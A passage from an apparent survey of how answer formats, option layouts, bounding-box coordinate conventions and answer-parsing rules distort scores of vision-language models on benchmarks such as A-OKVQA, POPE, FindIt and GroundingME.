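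On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision scored 89.9% when the options were labeled in the style "A." and separated by commas. It scored 42.4% when they were labeled in the style "(a)" and each was on its own line, which is the benchmark's standard layout. The change moved it from first place to sixth out of seven.

That drop comes almost entirely from replies in the wrong format. Only 47.5% of the replies in the standard layout were valid labels, and 89% of those were correct. This case is an exception to Rosenthal and colleagues' conclusion that failures to follow instructions play only a minor role across their experiments.

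They trace much of the layout effect to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers merge the bracket and the letter into one token, "(a", so the letter never appears by itself in the prompt. The scorer accepted only the bare letter, and the length limit allowed only a label, so a model that copied the merged token would have failed. That may be what happened here.

Roman numeral labels affected which options LLaVA-OneVision chose, not just how it formatted its replies. When each label was followed by a dot and each option had its own line, the model scored 91.1% with capital letters and 59.9% with Roman numerals, although more than 99% of its replies were valid in both cases. It chose some numerals too often.

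Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and its accuracy on A-OKVQA stayed between 77.1% and 78.7% in all 48 layouts. Qwen2.5-VL, however, lost no accuracy with merged labels. Newer models' accuracy also varies across layouts, though less than LLaVA-OneVision's did. On V*Bench, GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32B version in 7 of the 48 layouts, so a comparison in only one layout could have ranked the smaller model higher.

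In the agricultural test, the order of the answer options had little effect on average scores but a large effect on individual answers. Ranario and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions with the options in five random orders. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, but only 27% to 64% of the questions received the same answer in all five orders. Some of those changes were random, because three runs with a fixed order agreed on only 44% to 84% of the questions.

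A few models clearly favored or avoided certain answer positions. When the options came from the same dataset, Ministral-3-14B picked the first option 12.7% of the time, although that option was correct 17.5% of the time. Moving "None of the above" and "I don't know" from the end of the list to random positions lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 points for five of seven models.

### When the options give the answer away

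A model can answer a multiple-choice question without the image if the correct option is always in the same position. In an October 2026 test of 3D reasoning, models saw an object made of 10 to 15 cubes from two sides and had to say how many cubes it contained. The researchers asked this as an open question and then with five options, always placing the correct number third. Twelve open-weight models scored 39.0 points higher on average with the options. When the researchers removed the images, Gemma-4-31B chose the third option for all 100 objects and scored 100%.

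Shuffling the options would remove the cue from position, but other cues might remain. If the wrong numbers lie on both sides of the right one, a model can still pick the middle value. Models can also answer some open questions correctly without seeing the image. When the same researchers asked how many floors of an object were visible, three models given no images answered "3" every time and scored 43%, because 3 was the right answer for 43% of the objects.

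Ordinary multiple-choice questions can also contain clues to the answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, seven models scored between 38% and 51% on A-OKVQA without the image. The benchmark's questions normally have four options, so random choices would score 25%. A model can use general knowledge to judge some options more likely than others, with or without the image. These scores don't show how much the models relied on clues in the options and how much on clues in the question.

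### When several options may be right

Multiple selection removes the guarantee that exactly one option is correct. In a 2026 remote-sensing benchmark, models averaged 52.6% on single-choice questions and 16.6% on questions where they had to select every correct option. This is weaker evidence of a format effect than the swaps above, because the questions may also differ. For example, evaluators may reserve multiple selection for scenes with more objects or finer distinctions.

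Stricter scoring alone could produce much of the gap, as it does when a model must judge every image in a set correctly. If a model judged each of four options correctly 64% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole set right only 17% of the time. Random guessing would also score lower, falling from 25% when choosing one of four options to 6.7% when choosing among the 15 possible selections of one or more.

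Elimination also helps less when several options can be correct, because finding one doesn't rule out the others. A fair comparison would use the same images and options in both formats and also report accuracy for each option. If that accuracy held steady while the score for complete sets fell, the scoring rule would be the main cause of the drop.

### Yes/no answers when the object is hidden

A yes/no question names the object, and the rest of the scene may suggest whether it is there. *Seeing without Looking* tested how well seven models could answer POPE questions from such cues. Without an image, the models scored between 50% and 57%, so they needed some visual evidence. But with three quarters of the picture blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%, compared with 94% to 98% on the original images.

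The researchers then took questions about objects that were present and hid or replaced only the object in question.

| Change to the image | Share of yes answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 67–94% |
| Whole box around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with a different one | 27–63% |

Yes answers on the blacked-out images are hard to interpret because they can still be reasonable. A glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove, and an object behind a black box may still be there. Replacing the object is a better test, since the correct answer becomes no if the edit removed every instance of the object. After the replacement, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered yes 63% of the time, and even the most accurate of the six models in this test did so 27% of the time.

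A yes/no score also hides changes in the strength of the evidence, so a model can lose much of its support for an answer without losing any accuracy. Hiding or replacing the object shrank the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", but the answer changed only if the difference crossed zero.

Adding "unknown" as a third answer exposed some of this uncertainty, though not reliably. When random noise made up three quarters of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" on 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B on 78%. With no image, neither ever chose it. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it in any condition. The lack of a third option is therefore not the only reason models give definite answers without evidence. Similarly, Ranario and colleagues found that models chose "I don't know" about as often when the correct class was on the list as when it was missing.

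The researchers also asked an open question, instead of the yes/no one, about which objects the image contained. They measured how highly the object's name ranked among possible next tokens. Over 117 images, its median rank was 85 with the original image and 458 after the replacement. *Seeing without Looking* takes the low starting rank as a sign that the model barely represents the object. That is weak evidence, because an image contains many objects and a reply can begin with a word such as "The". The fall in rank is more informative because it shows that the output for the open question responded to the replacement.

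Free descriptions were also fairly stable. On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark that uses them, damaging the image made models invent more objects and mention fewer real ones, but the changes were limited unless the image was missing. The yes/no format therefore doesn't fully explain the stability on POPE. Coarse information about a scene seems to be enough to answer much of both kinds of test.

### Whether open answers are the better test

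Ranario and colleagues regard open accuracy as the realistic measure, because a grower would ask what is wrong with a plant without listing possible diseases. This is a good argument for a chatbot, but an app that offers a list of likely diseases is closer to multiple choice with options from the same dataset. Even when the open format is realistic, a wrong answer may not come from poor vision, because the model must also find a name that the grader accepts.

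The agricultural results show how much it matters whether a model can name the answer. Averaged over the models, accuracy on plant species was 50.0% with options from other datasets, 40.0% with options from the same dataset and 14.6% with open answers. Many of these datasets separate closely related species or varieties, sometimes under abbreviated or coded names that a model would be unlikely to produce unprompted. For ripeness and quality, where the labels are everyday words such as "ripe", open answers scored 39.5%, slightly above the 37.1% for options from other datasets.

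A small image classifier trained on ten photographs per class did best on species, at 79.5%, so the photographs contain enough detail to tell the species apart. The classifier's score does not prove that the VLMs perceived that detail. But the VLMs scored 40.0% when the options were similar species, well above the 17.8% that random choices scored across all tasks in that format, so they recognised more than their open answers showed.

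Grading open answers adds errors in both directions. Strict matching against the label "Ladies finger" rejects "okra", the same plant. Looser matching can accept the wrong disease because its name shares a word or part of a word with the right one. When Ranario and colleagues graded the same open answers with loose string matching and with a language-model judge, string matching gave scores 4.7 to 17.4 points higher. MiniCPM-V-4.7 scored 26.2% with the judge and 43.6% with string matching. It scored 37.3% on multiple choice with options from other datasets, so open answers appear to lower its score when graded by the judge and raise it when graded by string matching.

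The judge is probably closer to the truth, because it accepts only answers specific enough to exclude the other classes. It still makes mistakes, though. In a sample of answers, it matched a human's verdict 95% of the time when earlier versions of its instructions gave the same verdict as each other, but only 79% of the time when they differed.

*SpatiaLab* (2026) asks 1,400 questions about spatial relations in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. Models scored 10% to 25% lower with open answers. People also scored lower, although the answer format does not change how well they see. At least part of the models' drop may therefore come from vague questions, missing hints or strict grading rather than from poorer visual grounding.

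Rosenthal and colleagues showed each model its own open answer along with the image and the options, then asked it to choose an option. On A-OKVQA with capital letters, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 87.7% of the time, although the judge had accepted only 30.3% of its open answers. So on at least 57% of the questions, it picked the right option after giving an open answer that the judge had rejected.

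The model could have done this by ignoring its earlier answer, but on V*Bench seeing that answer lowered its accuracy from 79.9% to 73.9%, so it did not always ignore it. Reading the rejected A-OKVQA answers would help show whether the judge was too strict, which would be the case if most of them express the correct option in other words. If they describe something else, the list of options supplied information that the model had not drawn from the image.

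## Pointing with coordinates or choosing a marked region

Questions about where something is can also be open-ended or multiple-choice. A model can write the coordinates of a box or pick from regions marked in advance. Writing coordinates adds a difficulty that naming an object doesn't have, because the same four numbers describe different boxes under different conventions.

### How evaluators score a box

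The most common convention gives the positions of the box's left, top, right and bottom edges, in that order, measured from the top left corner of the image. Evaluators compare the model's box with the correct one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

A predicted box usually counts as correct only if its IoU with the reference box is above 0.5. A box of the right size has an IoU of exactly 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. If it is shifted both sideways and vertically, shifts of about 18% of its width and height are enough for it to fail.

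That leaves very little room for error with small objects. *GroundingME* (Li, Li et al., 2025) shows an image 7,680 pixels wide in which the target, a girl squatting on a raft, fills a box of 98 by 82 pixels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could use tools to crop and enlarge the image, returned a box of about 170 by 130 pixels that covers nearly three quarters of the correct one. The IoU is 0.24, so the reply scores zero, the same as a box that misses the girl entirely.

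If an evaluator misreads a model's coordinate scale, a nearly perfect box can score as a complete miss. Suppose an image is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and a dog fills the box from (1200, 648) to (1500, 864). Many models give coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999 in each direction instead of in pixels. On that scale the correct reply is 624, 599, 780, 799. The IoU is 0.99 if the evaluator converts these numbers back to pixels, but 0 if the evaluator reads them as pixels, because the box's right edge is then at 780, far to the left of the dog. On an image of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, both readings give nearly the same box, so a pilot on images of that size would not reveal the mistake.

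### Four plausible numbers with another meaning

*FindIt*, a June 2026 benchmark covering nine models and 13 datasets, tests whether models obey a requested box format. For each model, the researchers first ran a small trial with everyday photographs, asking for boxes in several forms, including two corners, one corner with a width and height, a centre with a width and height, and versions with the vertical coordinate first. They measured accuracy by F1, pairing each predicted box with at most one correct box and counting a pair as a match if its IoU was at least 0.5.

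Asking for a centre, a width and a height produced the clearest failure. The open models mostly returned four numbers in the right layout, but almost all the boxes were wrong. The researchers then reinterpreted the same numbers as the coordinates of two corners.

| Model | Readable replies (%) | F1, read as centre and size | F1, same replies read as corners | F1 when asked for corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
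| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 100 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100 | 5.6 | 40.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 31.6 |

These figures come from plain-text replies to 50 queries per model, so differences of a few points mean little. For Gemma, "corners" means its preferred order, with the vertical coordinate first.

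The researchers conclude that models tend to write boxes in the format they learned in training, whatever the prompt requests. For example, the reply 600, 400, 800, 600 is a square 200 units wide if read as two corners, but an 800 by 600 box containing that square if read as a centre, width and height. The IoU between the two boxes is only 8%, and the average for misread replies was 4% to 12%. Defining the four numbers in the prompt hardly helped most open models, though Qwen3.5 with thinking turned on rose from 0 to 20.2 in plain text.

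Rereading recovered almost all of Qwen3-VL's score but only about half of Gemma's, so the unfamiliar request may also have made Gemma's boxes worse. Perhaps Gemma sometimes followed the request or changed the order of its coordinates.

The valid-reply rate does not reveal this problem. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for corners with the horizontal coordinate first, all its replies were readable, but its F1 was only 5.7. When they left the format open, it put the vertical coordinate first and scored 76.6. GPT-5.4 followed instructions much better, with an F1 between 32 and 42 across four box formats, but its best result was well below those of Qwen3-VL and Gemini in their own formats. In plain text, GPT-5.4 ranked first of the three models when the prompt required one corner with a width and height, and last when it left the format open.

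*FindIt* deals with this by choosing a format for each model. It runs the best plain-text format and the best JSON format from the trial on the full datasets, along with a prompt that leaves the format open if the model's replies to it are usable. For each task, it reports the result from the format with the highest average. This is fairer than using one fixed format, but it slightly favours lucky results because the format is chosen on the same images that determine the final score. The gap between GLM-4.6V (68.3) and Qwen3-VL (67.8) on finding objects from descriptions is too small to establish which is better.

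Pixel coordinates are also harder to interpret because a provider may shrink an image before the model processes it. For scenes of about 8,192 by 6,144 pixels, the researchers sent half-size copies to the closed models. OpenAI's system then reduced these to roughly 2,048 by 1,536, so GPT-5.4's coordinates had to be multiplied by four to fit the original scene. Its F1 for finding a particular object was at most 0.3 on these scenes, compared with 47.9 on images from robot videos. Lost detail or a remaining mismatch in scale could explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the order of its coordinates between queries on this task, so no single rule could be used to read all its replies.

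### Readable boxes in the wrong place

GroundingME makes the search itself harder. Its 1,005 descriptions require models to distinguish similar objects, follow spatial relations, and find small or partly hidden targets. A fifth of the descriptions match nothing in the image, and the correct answer for those is a null value instead of a box. The best of 25 models, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 45.1% without thinking and 49.8% with it.

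The null cases account for part of that low score. With thinking off, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B never gave a null reply when it should have, which lowered its score by 20 percentage points. It was right on 56% of the descriptions that do match an object. Most other models also scored 0% on the null cases, although the prompt allowed a null reply. This is a response bias like always answering "yes" in POPE, except that here the model always draws a box.

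Training can shift the bias. Li, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture that included descriptions without a match. Its accuracy on such descriptions rose from 0% to as much as 27.9%, but its accuracy on the other descriptions fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or lower.

Unreadable replies explain little of Qwen3-VL-8B's difficulty with *GroundingME*. The model scored only 31.0%, even though 98.6% of its replies followed the format and the researchers repaired the rest by rule. Five different prompts gave an average of 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The prompt also used Qwen3-VL's own field name and coordinate order, so a wrong convention is unlikely to explain the model's errors.

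The researchers put the vertical coordinate first for Gemini 2.5 because this improved its accuracy, but they mention no such change for the other models. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.4%, which may reflect coordinate order more than its vision, because its successor, Gemma-4, scores near zero in FindIt when the order is wrong. Swapping the coordinates in Gemma-3's saved replies would show whether it does, without new queries.

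The threshold can also change which model ranks higher. At an IoU of 0.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B beats the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B by 29.6% to 21.1%. At 0.9, the smaller model is slightly ahead, at 10.9% to 10.5%. The larger model finds more of the objects, but the smaller one draws a tight box around a larger share of those it finds. A low threshold is better for testing grounding, and a high one is better for an application that will cut the object out of the picture.

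#### The missing commercial models

The researchers left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 out of the results because these models' boxes were displaced and distorted. They tried reading the coordinates as pixels and on a 0–999 scale, but found no format that gave usable boxes.

Their one published example suggests that hidden resizing may be part of the problem for GPT-5. The target is a green stool at 544, 1102, 940, 1498, and GPT-5 replied 320, 600, 520, 760. The two boxes don't overlap, but multiplying all four of GPT-5's numbers by 1.84 gives a box with an IoU of 0.64, which would count as correct. We would expect this if the model measured pixels on a shrunken copy of the image. No single factor would make Claude's or Grok's boxes in the same example count as correct.

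A factor fitted to one example after the fact is weak evidence. An evaluator could test the idea by sending images small enough that the provider doesn't resize them, or by calculating the factor from the provider's documented resizing rules. Leaving the three models out was better than publishing near-zero scores, which readers would have mistaken for a measure of the models' vision.

### Writing a box or choosing a numbered one

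If writing coordinates is the obstacle, models should do better when the evaluator draws numbered boxes and asks them to pick one. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal et al., 2026) compares the two formats on crowded scenes. Its benchmark asks about one object among many of its kind, for example what colour pot a particular plant is in. On average, the image contains 48 other objects of the target's category.

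The researchers tested six open models in two formats. In one, they marked four candidate boxes on the image, and the model chose the one that fitted the description. In the other, they left the image unmarked, and the model wrote the coordinates of a box on a scale from 0 to 1,000. This box counted as correct if it overlapped more with the target than with any other object the annotators had labelled, with no IoU threshold to reach.

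| Model | Choosing a marked box (%) | Writing coordinates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3 | 25.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.4 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 54.8 | 17.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 52.9 | 9.1 |
| Random choice | 25 | about 9 |

Mundra and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the smaller set of possible answers. A typical image has about 14 labelled objects, so marking four of them removes most of the wrong answers. They support this by dividing each score by the score expected from chance, which gives 2.1 to 2.4 for marked boxes and 0.9 to 2.8 for coordinates. But these ratios correct poorly for chance, because a perfect score would be only 4 times chance for marked boxes and 11 times for coordinates.

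The forced-choice formula from signal detection theory gives a better estimate. The models averaged 55% with marked boxes, which corresponds to a d' of about 1. With the same d' and 14 candidates instead of four, accuracy would be about 28%. The models averaged 16% when they wrote coordinates. So about two thirds of the 40-point gap could come from the number of candidates, if the marked distractors were as confusing as the unmarked ones.

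The remaining 12 points or so could have several causes. A drawn box shows the model where each candidate is and where it ends, and may direct its attention to small objects. Some models may also write coordinates on the wrong scale. FindIt treats Qwen2.5-VL as a model that writes pixel coordinates, and here it scored no better than chance when the prompt required a scale from 0 to 1,000. The real photographs measure about 2,500 by 1,500 pixels, so pixel coordinates read on that scale would be far from the target. The synthetic images measure 1,024 by 1,024, so the same mistake would cause little error. If Qwen2.5-VL does much better on the synthetic images than on the real ones, the scale is the likely cause.

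#### Giving the location alone or with an answer

Mundra and colleagues also asked models to answer a question about the object and give its location in the same reply. All six models scored higher on coordinates when asked only for the location, by 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points. The gap between coordinates and marked boxes remains when the model gives only a location, so the combined prompt can't explain it.

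With marked boxes, the effect of the combined prompt depended on the model. Based on the reported figures, the four InternVL models again did better when asked for the location alone, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 2.7 points higher, and Qwen3-VL-8B 9.1 points higher, when they also answered the question. Working out the colour of the pot may have helped Qwen3-VL choose the right plant, or the wording of the combined prompt may have suited it better.

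### Quoting the evidence instead of locating it

In a document, a model can show where it found an answer by giving the coordinates of the paragraph, but it can also copy out the sentence and let a program find it on the page. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) compared the two methods with six open models on a set of English and Chinese questions.

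When the models quoted, the procedure had three parts:

1. A layout parser divides each page into regions such as paragraphs, tables and figures.
2. The model answers the question and quotes its evidence word for word. For a table or figure, it quotes the caption or a note.
3. A retrieval program matches each quote to one of the regions.

The models located at most 8% of the evidence with coordinates and between 26% and 47% with quotes. The share of attribution hallucinations, in which the answer is right but the evidence region is wrong, fell by roughly half with quotes. The quality of the answers hardly changed.

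Liu and colleagues conclude that coordinates limit what a model can express about its evidence. The result supports that, because a model that had picked its answer without using the relevant passage would often quote the wrong one. But quoting also makes the task easier, because the parser supplies regions with exact borders and the retrieval program locates the quoted text. The gain is therefore good evidence that the models can identify their evidence, but it is no evidence that they can locate it on the page.

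### Telling hidden ability from an easier task

Reinterpreting the coordinates in FindIt gives the clearest evidence of hidden ability in these experiments. Only the program that interpreted the replies changed, so the numbers must already have contained the location. However, the evaluator must choose the new interpretation on separate images, because trying many conventions on each reply and keeping the one that fits best would make some wrong boxes count as correct by luck.

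A control for answer format has to give both formats the same help. For the crowded scenes, an evaluator could match the box the model wrote to whichever of the four candidates it overlaps most, so that random choice would score 25% in both formats. If accuracy with coordinates then rose to the level of accuracy with marked boxes, the shorter list of options would explain the gap. If it remained lower, the cause would be either the difficulty of writing coordinates or the help that visible marks give. The evaluator could separate these two causes by showing the marked image and still asking for coordinates.

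An evaluation of quoting needs two controls. The first moves each box the model writes to the nearest region from the layout parser, so that coordinates get the same exact borders as quotes. The second runs the retrieval program on the question and answer without the model's quote. If the program still finds the evidence nearly as often, the quote adds little.

### Scores that require both the answer and the evidence

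A benchmark that reports answer accuracy and location accuracy separately doesn't show how often a model gets both right on the same question. Suppose one model gives the right answer and the right location on half of the questions and gets both wrong on the rest. A second model gives the right answer with the wrong location on half, and the wrong answer with the right location on the other half. Both models score 50% on both measures, but the second never gives a correct answer with the correct location.

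*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that combines the correctness of an answer with the accuracy of its visual evidence. For each question, the model must answer in words and mark the pixels that support the answer. A language model judges the answer as right (1) or wrong (0). The evidence score is the average IoU over the marked areas, with missing or extra areas counted as zero. For the 314 of 1,157 questions whose image contains no valid evidence, the evidence score is 1 if the model marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

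The combined score for a question is the geometric mean of the answer and evidence scores, √(answer × evidence), after a smoothing step that keeps some credit for partial success. Without the smoothing, a wrong answer would score 0 however good the evidence, and a right answer with an evidence score of 0.25 would score 0.5. The square root penalizes loose outlines less than an evidence threshold of 0.5 would, since the threshold would give that right answer a score of 0.

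A combined score gives less credit for guessing, but it is also affected by every fault in the format the model uses to report its evidence. Mundra and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the model wrote coordinates, it got both the answer and the location right in 14.5% of cases, and 70% of its correct answers came with a wrong location. When it chose a marked box, those figures were 32.6% and 28%. Its answer accuracy was about the same in both formats, at 47.8% with coordinates and 45.5% with marked boxes. An evaluator who saw only the coordinate results might conclude that the model mostly guesses, so evaluators should report the combined score alongside separate scores for answers and locations.

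## How evaluators correct scores for format failures

Suppose an evaluator shows a model 200 sets of three photographs and asks it to list the photographs in each set that match "a dog on a beach". The parser can read 160 of the replies, and 120 of those are entirely correct. The strict score, which counts unreadable replies as wrong, is 120/200, or 60%. Conditional accuracy, which counts only readable replies, is 120/160, or 75%. If the other 40 replies had been readable, the model would have scored between 60%, if all 40 were wrong, and 80%, if all were right.

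The range from 60% to 80% requires no assumption about the missing answers. The 75% figure is correct only if the model would have been right as often on the unreadable sets as on the rest, and it is too high if the unreadable replies are mostly to hard sets. Suppose 100 of the sets are easy and 100 are hard. The model gives readable replies to all the easy sets, with 90 correct, and to 60 of the hard ones, with 30 correct. If it would also have got half of the other 40 hard sets right, its true accuracy is 70%. A model with the same perception and no format failures would score 70% and rank below this one, which scores 75%.

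Text-only tests suggest that parsing failures are often more frequent on harder questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the parser failed on 0.3% of Llama-3 8B's replies to ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, and on 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a much harder set. For Gemma-3 27B, the failure rate rose from 0.0% to 3.6%. These figures compare different tests, so they are only indirect evidence about hard and easy questions within one test.

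Evaluators disagree about how to score refusals and unreadable replies. *JMed48k* counts them as wrong because an exam measures whether a model produced the correct answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them because they are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations", though that reason better supports counting them as wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also excludes them, but reports a second score that counts them as failures. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) keeps them in the total and reports the invalid rate separately.

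If most replies are unreadable, no method of averaging gives a reliable accuracy, so the evaluator has to recover the missing answers or collect new ones. Most of Qwen3.8-27B's replies in *WorldPhy* were unreadable, and its lowest and highest possible accuracies were 87 points apart.

### Reading the stored replies again

A more tolerant parser is the easiest remedy, because it works on replies the evaluator already has. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, parsed its replies again with patterns that allow for bold type, code marks and reasoning before the answer. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), none of GPT-4o's replies to a set of maths problems were valid JSON under one prompt, because the model wrapped them in code-block marks. With a fallback parser, accuracy was 95.7%.

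In the example with 200 sets, a looser parser might read 25 of the 40 rejected replies and find 15 of them correct. The strict score would rise to 67.5%, and the highest possible score would fall to 75%.

Looser rules can also find answers that are not there. VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for testing VLMs, has a script for a Chinese exam benchmark, *cmmmu.py*. In a public copy of that script, the parser first looks for an option letter in brackets. If there is none, it counts every capital A, B, C and D in the reply. For "Answer: B" it finds one A, in "Answer", and one B, so it wrongly returns "AB". That rarely matters for replies in Chinese, but another fault does. On true-or-false questions, the script looks for 正确 ("correct") before it looks for 不正确 ("incorrect"). The longer word contains the shorter one, so the script counts a reply of 不正确 as "correct".

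*MMCR* (2025) avoids the first fault by accepting a letter only if the reply contains exactly one option letter. If that fails, the program searches for the text of an option. Evaluators should check a sample by hand whatever rules they use. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* did this for 500 replies and reports that its parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

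### Asking a second model to extract the answer

A language model can find answers in wordings that no matching rule covers. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that tries exact matching first and, if that fails, prompts a model such as ChatGPT to choose the option closest in meaning to the reply. This extractor may supply an answer the tested model never gave. For example, it could match "The photograph is too dark to tell" to one of the options, so it needs a way to return none.

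In recent checks on text-only models, such methods erred about 1% to 5% of the time. The extractor in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) was right 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. It was slightly less accurate on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from other models, and such differences can distort a ranking. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, used rules to score clear choices and a vote of three language models to score unclear or open answers. Their scores agreed with human verdicts 95.3% of the time in a sample of 200 replies.

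If an extractor with a 5% error rate handled all 200 joint replies, it would misread 10, which could move the score by up to 5 points. If it handled only the 40 that the rules could not parse, it would misread two, which could move the score by up to 1 point. But those 40 are probably harder than the average reply, so the evaluator should measure the extractor's error rate on them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead sends every multiple-choice reply through both a set of patterns and GPT-4o-mini, and uses the model's result whenever there is one.

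### What evaluation toolkits do by default

According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* guide, the toolkit uses a language model to extract answers only if the user has set an API key. Otherwise, it searches the reply for "Yes", "No" or an option letter. Two people can therefore get different scores from the same command and model. The guide also warns that the evaluation may fail if a locally run extractor follows instructions poorly, so the extractor can have format failures too.

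Scores also depend on the toolkit's version. According to VLMEvalKit's README, *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*, an August 2025 update sent more replies to the extractor and slightly raised multiple-choice scores. According to the same README, a spreadsheet cell holds at most 32,767 characters, so the toolkit's default file format can cut off a long reply, possibly before the answer. Another toolkit, EvalScope, can score models with its own code or with VLMEvalKit's. According to EvalScope's *VLMEvalKit* page, the two differ in prompts and extraction rules, and a study should use only one of them.

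Programs also differ in what they do when every rule has failed:

- The CMMMU script picks one of the options at random. So does an old evaluation script for LLaVA, of which there is a copy on Hugging Face.
- InfoChartQA's *compare_multiple.py* records a value that can't match any option, so the reply counts as wrong.
- The *string utils* file on GitCode, from a training toolkit called MindSpeed-MM, records the answer as option "Z", which has the same effect.

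If the 200 replies in the example were answers to four-option questions, replacing the 40 unreadable ones with random choices would add about 10 correct answers and raise the score from 60% to about 65%. On true-or-false questions, the score would rise to about 70%. A model that never gave a readable answer would score about the same as one that guessed at random.

### Trying the query again

A retry helps if failures occur by chance. If each reply has an independent 20% chance of being unreadable, one retry would reduce the 40 unreadable sets to about eight, but if the model always fails on the same sets, all 40 remain. *ScopeBench* repeated the queries whose replies its looser patterns could not read, and recovered none of them. A retry also doesn't help if the model always picks the most probable token, since an unchanged prompt should produce the same reply.

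Retrying failed queries can reward a model for following a bad instruction. The benchmark of emotion portraits repeats a query up to 20 times until the reply rates exactly 25 emotions. Hallmen and colleagues left these retries out of their main results because they measure compliance with that instruction, not visual perception. Adding the retries raised Gemma-3-12B's agreement with the experts by 0.044, but raised the average across the eleven models by only 0.004.

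Retrying with a stricter instruction also means that the final score combines answers to two different prompts, and changing the prompt can shift how likely a model is to answer yes. Evaluators who retry should also publish the score from the first attempt.

### Constrained decoding

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens that break the format can't lower the expected strict score if the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and if the format permits the correct answer. In their notation,

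P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / Z*

where P(Y*) is the probability that the model writes the correct answer Y* without the constraint, and P_C(Y*) is the probability with it. To get Z*, one takes the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step of the correct answer and multiplies these totals together. Z* is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged.

For example, a model asked about one photograph might begin its reply with "yes" with probability 30%, "no" with 10% and "The" with 60%. If only "yes" and "no" are permitted, Z* is 0.4, and the probabilities become 75% and 25%. This raises the chance of a correct one-word answer, whichever answer is correct. But "The" might have begun "The dog is in a garden", which clearly means no. A tolerant parser or an extractor could have read that sentence correctly, while the constraint replaces it with "yes" 75% of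 the time. In the proof, that sentence counts as wrong, so the proof does not cover this case.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on text-only models. In one task, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of four words. Each reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer. Constraining the extraction, with the same prompt and reasoning, raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Part of the gain came from a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters, which helps correct the answer as well as its format. In a test with photographs, a rule that permits exactly three verdicts only repeats what the prompt specifies, but a rule that permits exactly one "yes" would reveal how many photographs match.

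When the six models had to reason inside a JSON object, four scored 13 to 21 points lower than when they reasoned freely and only the final answer was constrained. One scored about the same, and Qwen3-8B scored 6 points higher. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to the prompt, not the constraint. An evaluator who adds a constraint and a new prompt at the same time can't tell which one changed the score.

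*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that constrained decoding left errors of meaning, and that their extent depended on model size. The overhead depends on the method. *When Correct Isn't Usable* found that constrained replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as replies to a plain prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that constrains only the final answer, and it added fewer than 15 tokens. Constrained decoding may also be impossible for models accessed through an API, as in ROPE.

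### Scoring by probability

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can compare the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of parsing the written reply, so every item gets an answer. For multiple-choice questions, this usually gives the same result as parsing. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) compared the two methods on 536,781 answers from VLMs, and they agreed on 96.6%. The 3.4% disagreement could still matter when two models' scores are a point apart.

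Comparing the first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no" works only if the model was about to answer. Hallmen and colleagues therefore report the answer mass, the share of the first token's probability that falls on any form of "yes" or "no". In three models trained to reason before answering, the answer mass was less than one in a million, so the comparison was between two tokens the models would almost never have produced. Starting each reply with "Answer:" solved this, and the average answer mass was at least 80% in every run they reported.

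A high answer mass does not prove that the probabilities are a good measure. Gemma-3-4B had an answer mass of 96.5% without the prefix, yet adding the prefix raised its agreement with the experts by 0.139. That gain is larger than the average difference between probabilities and written lists.

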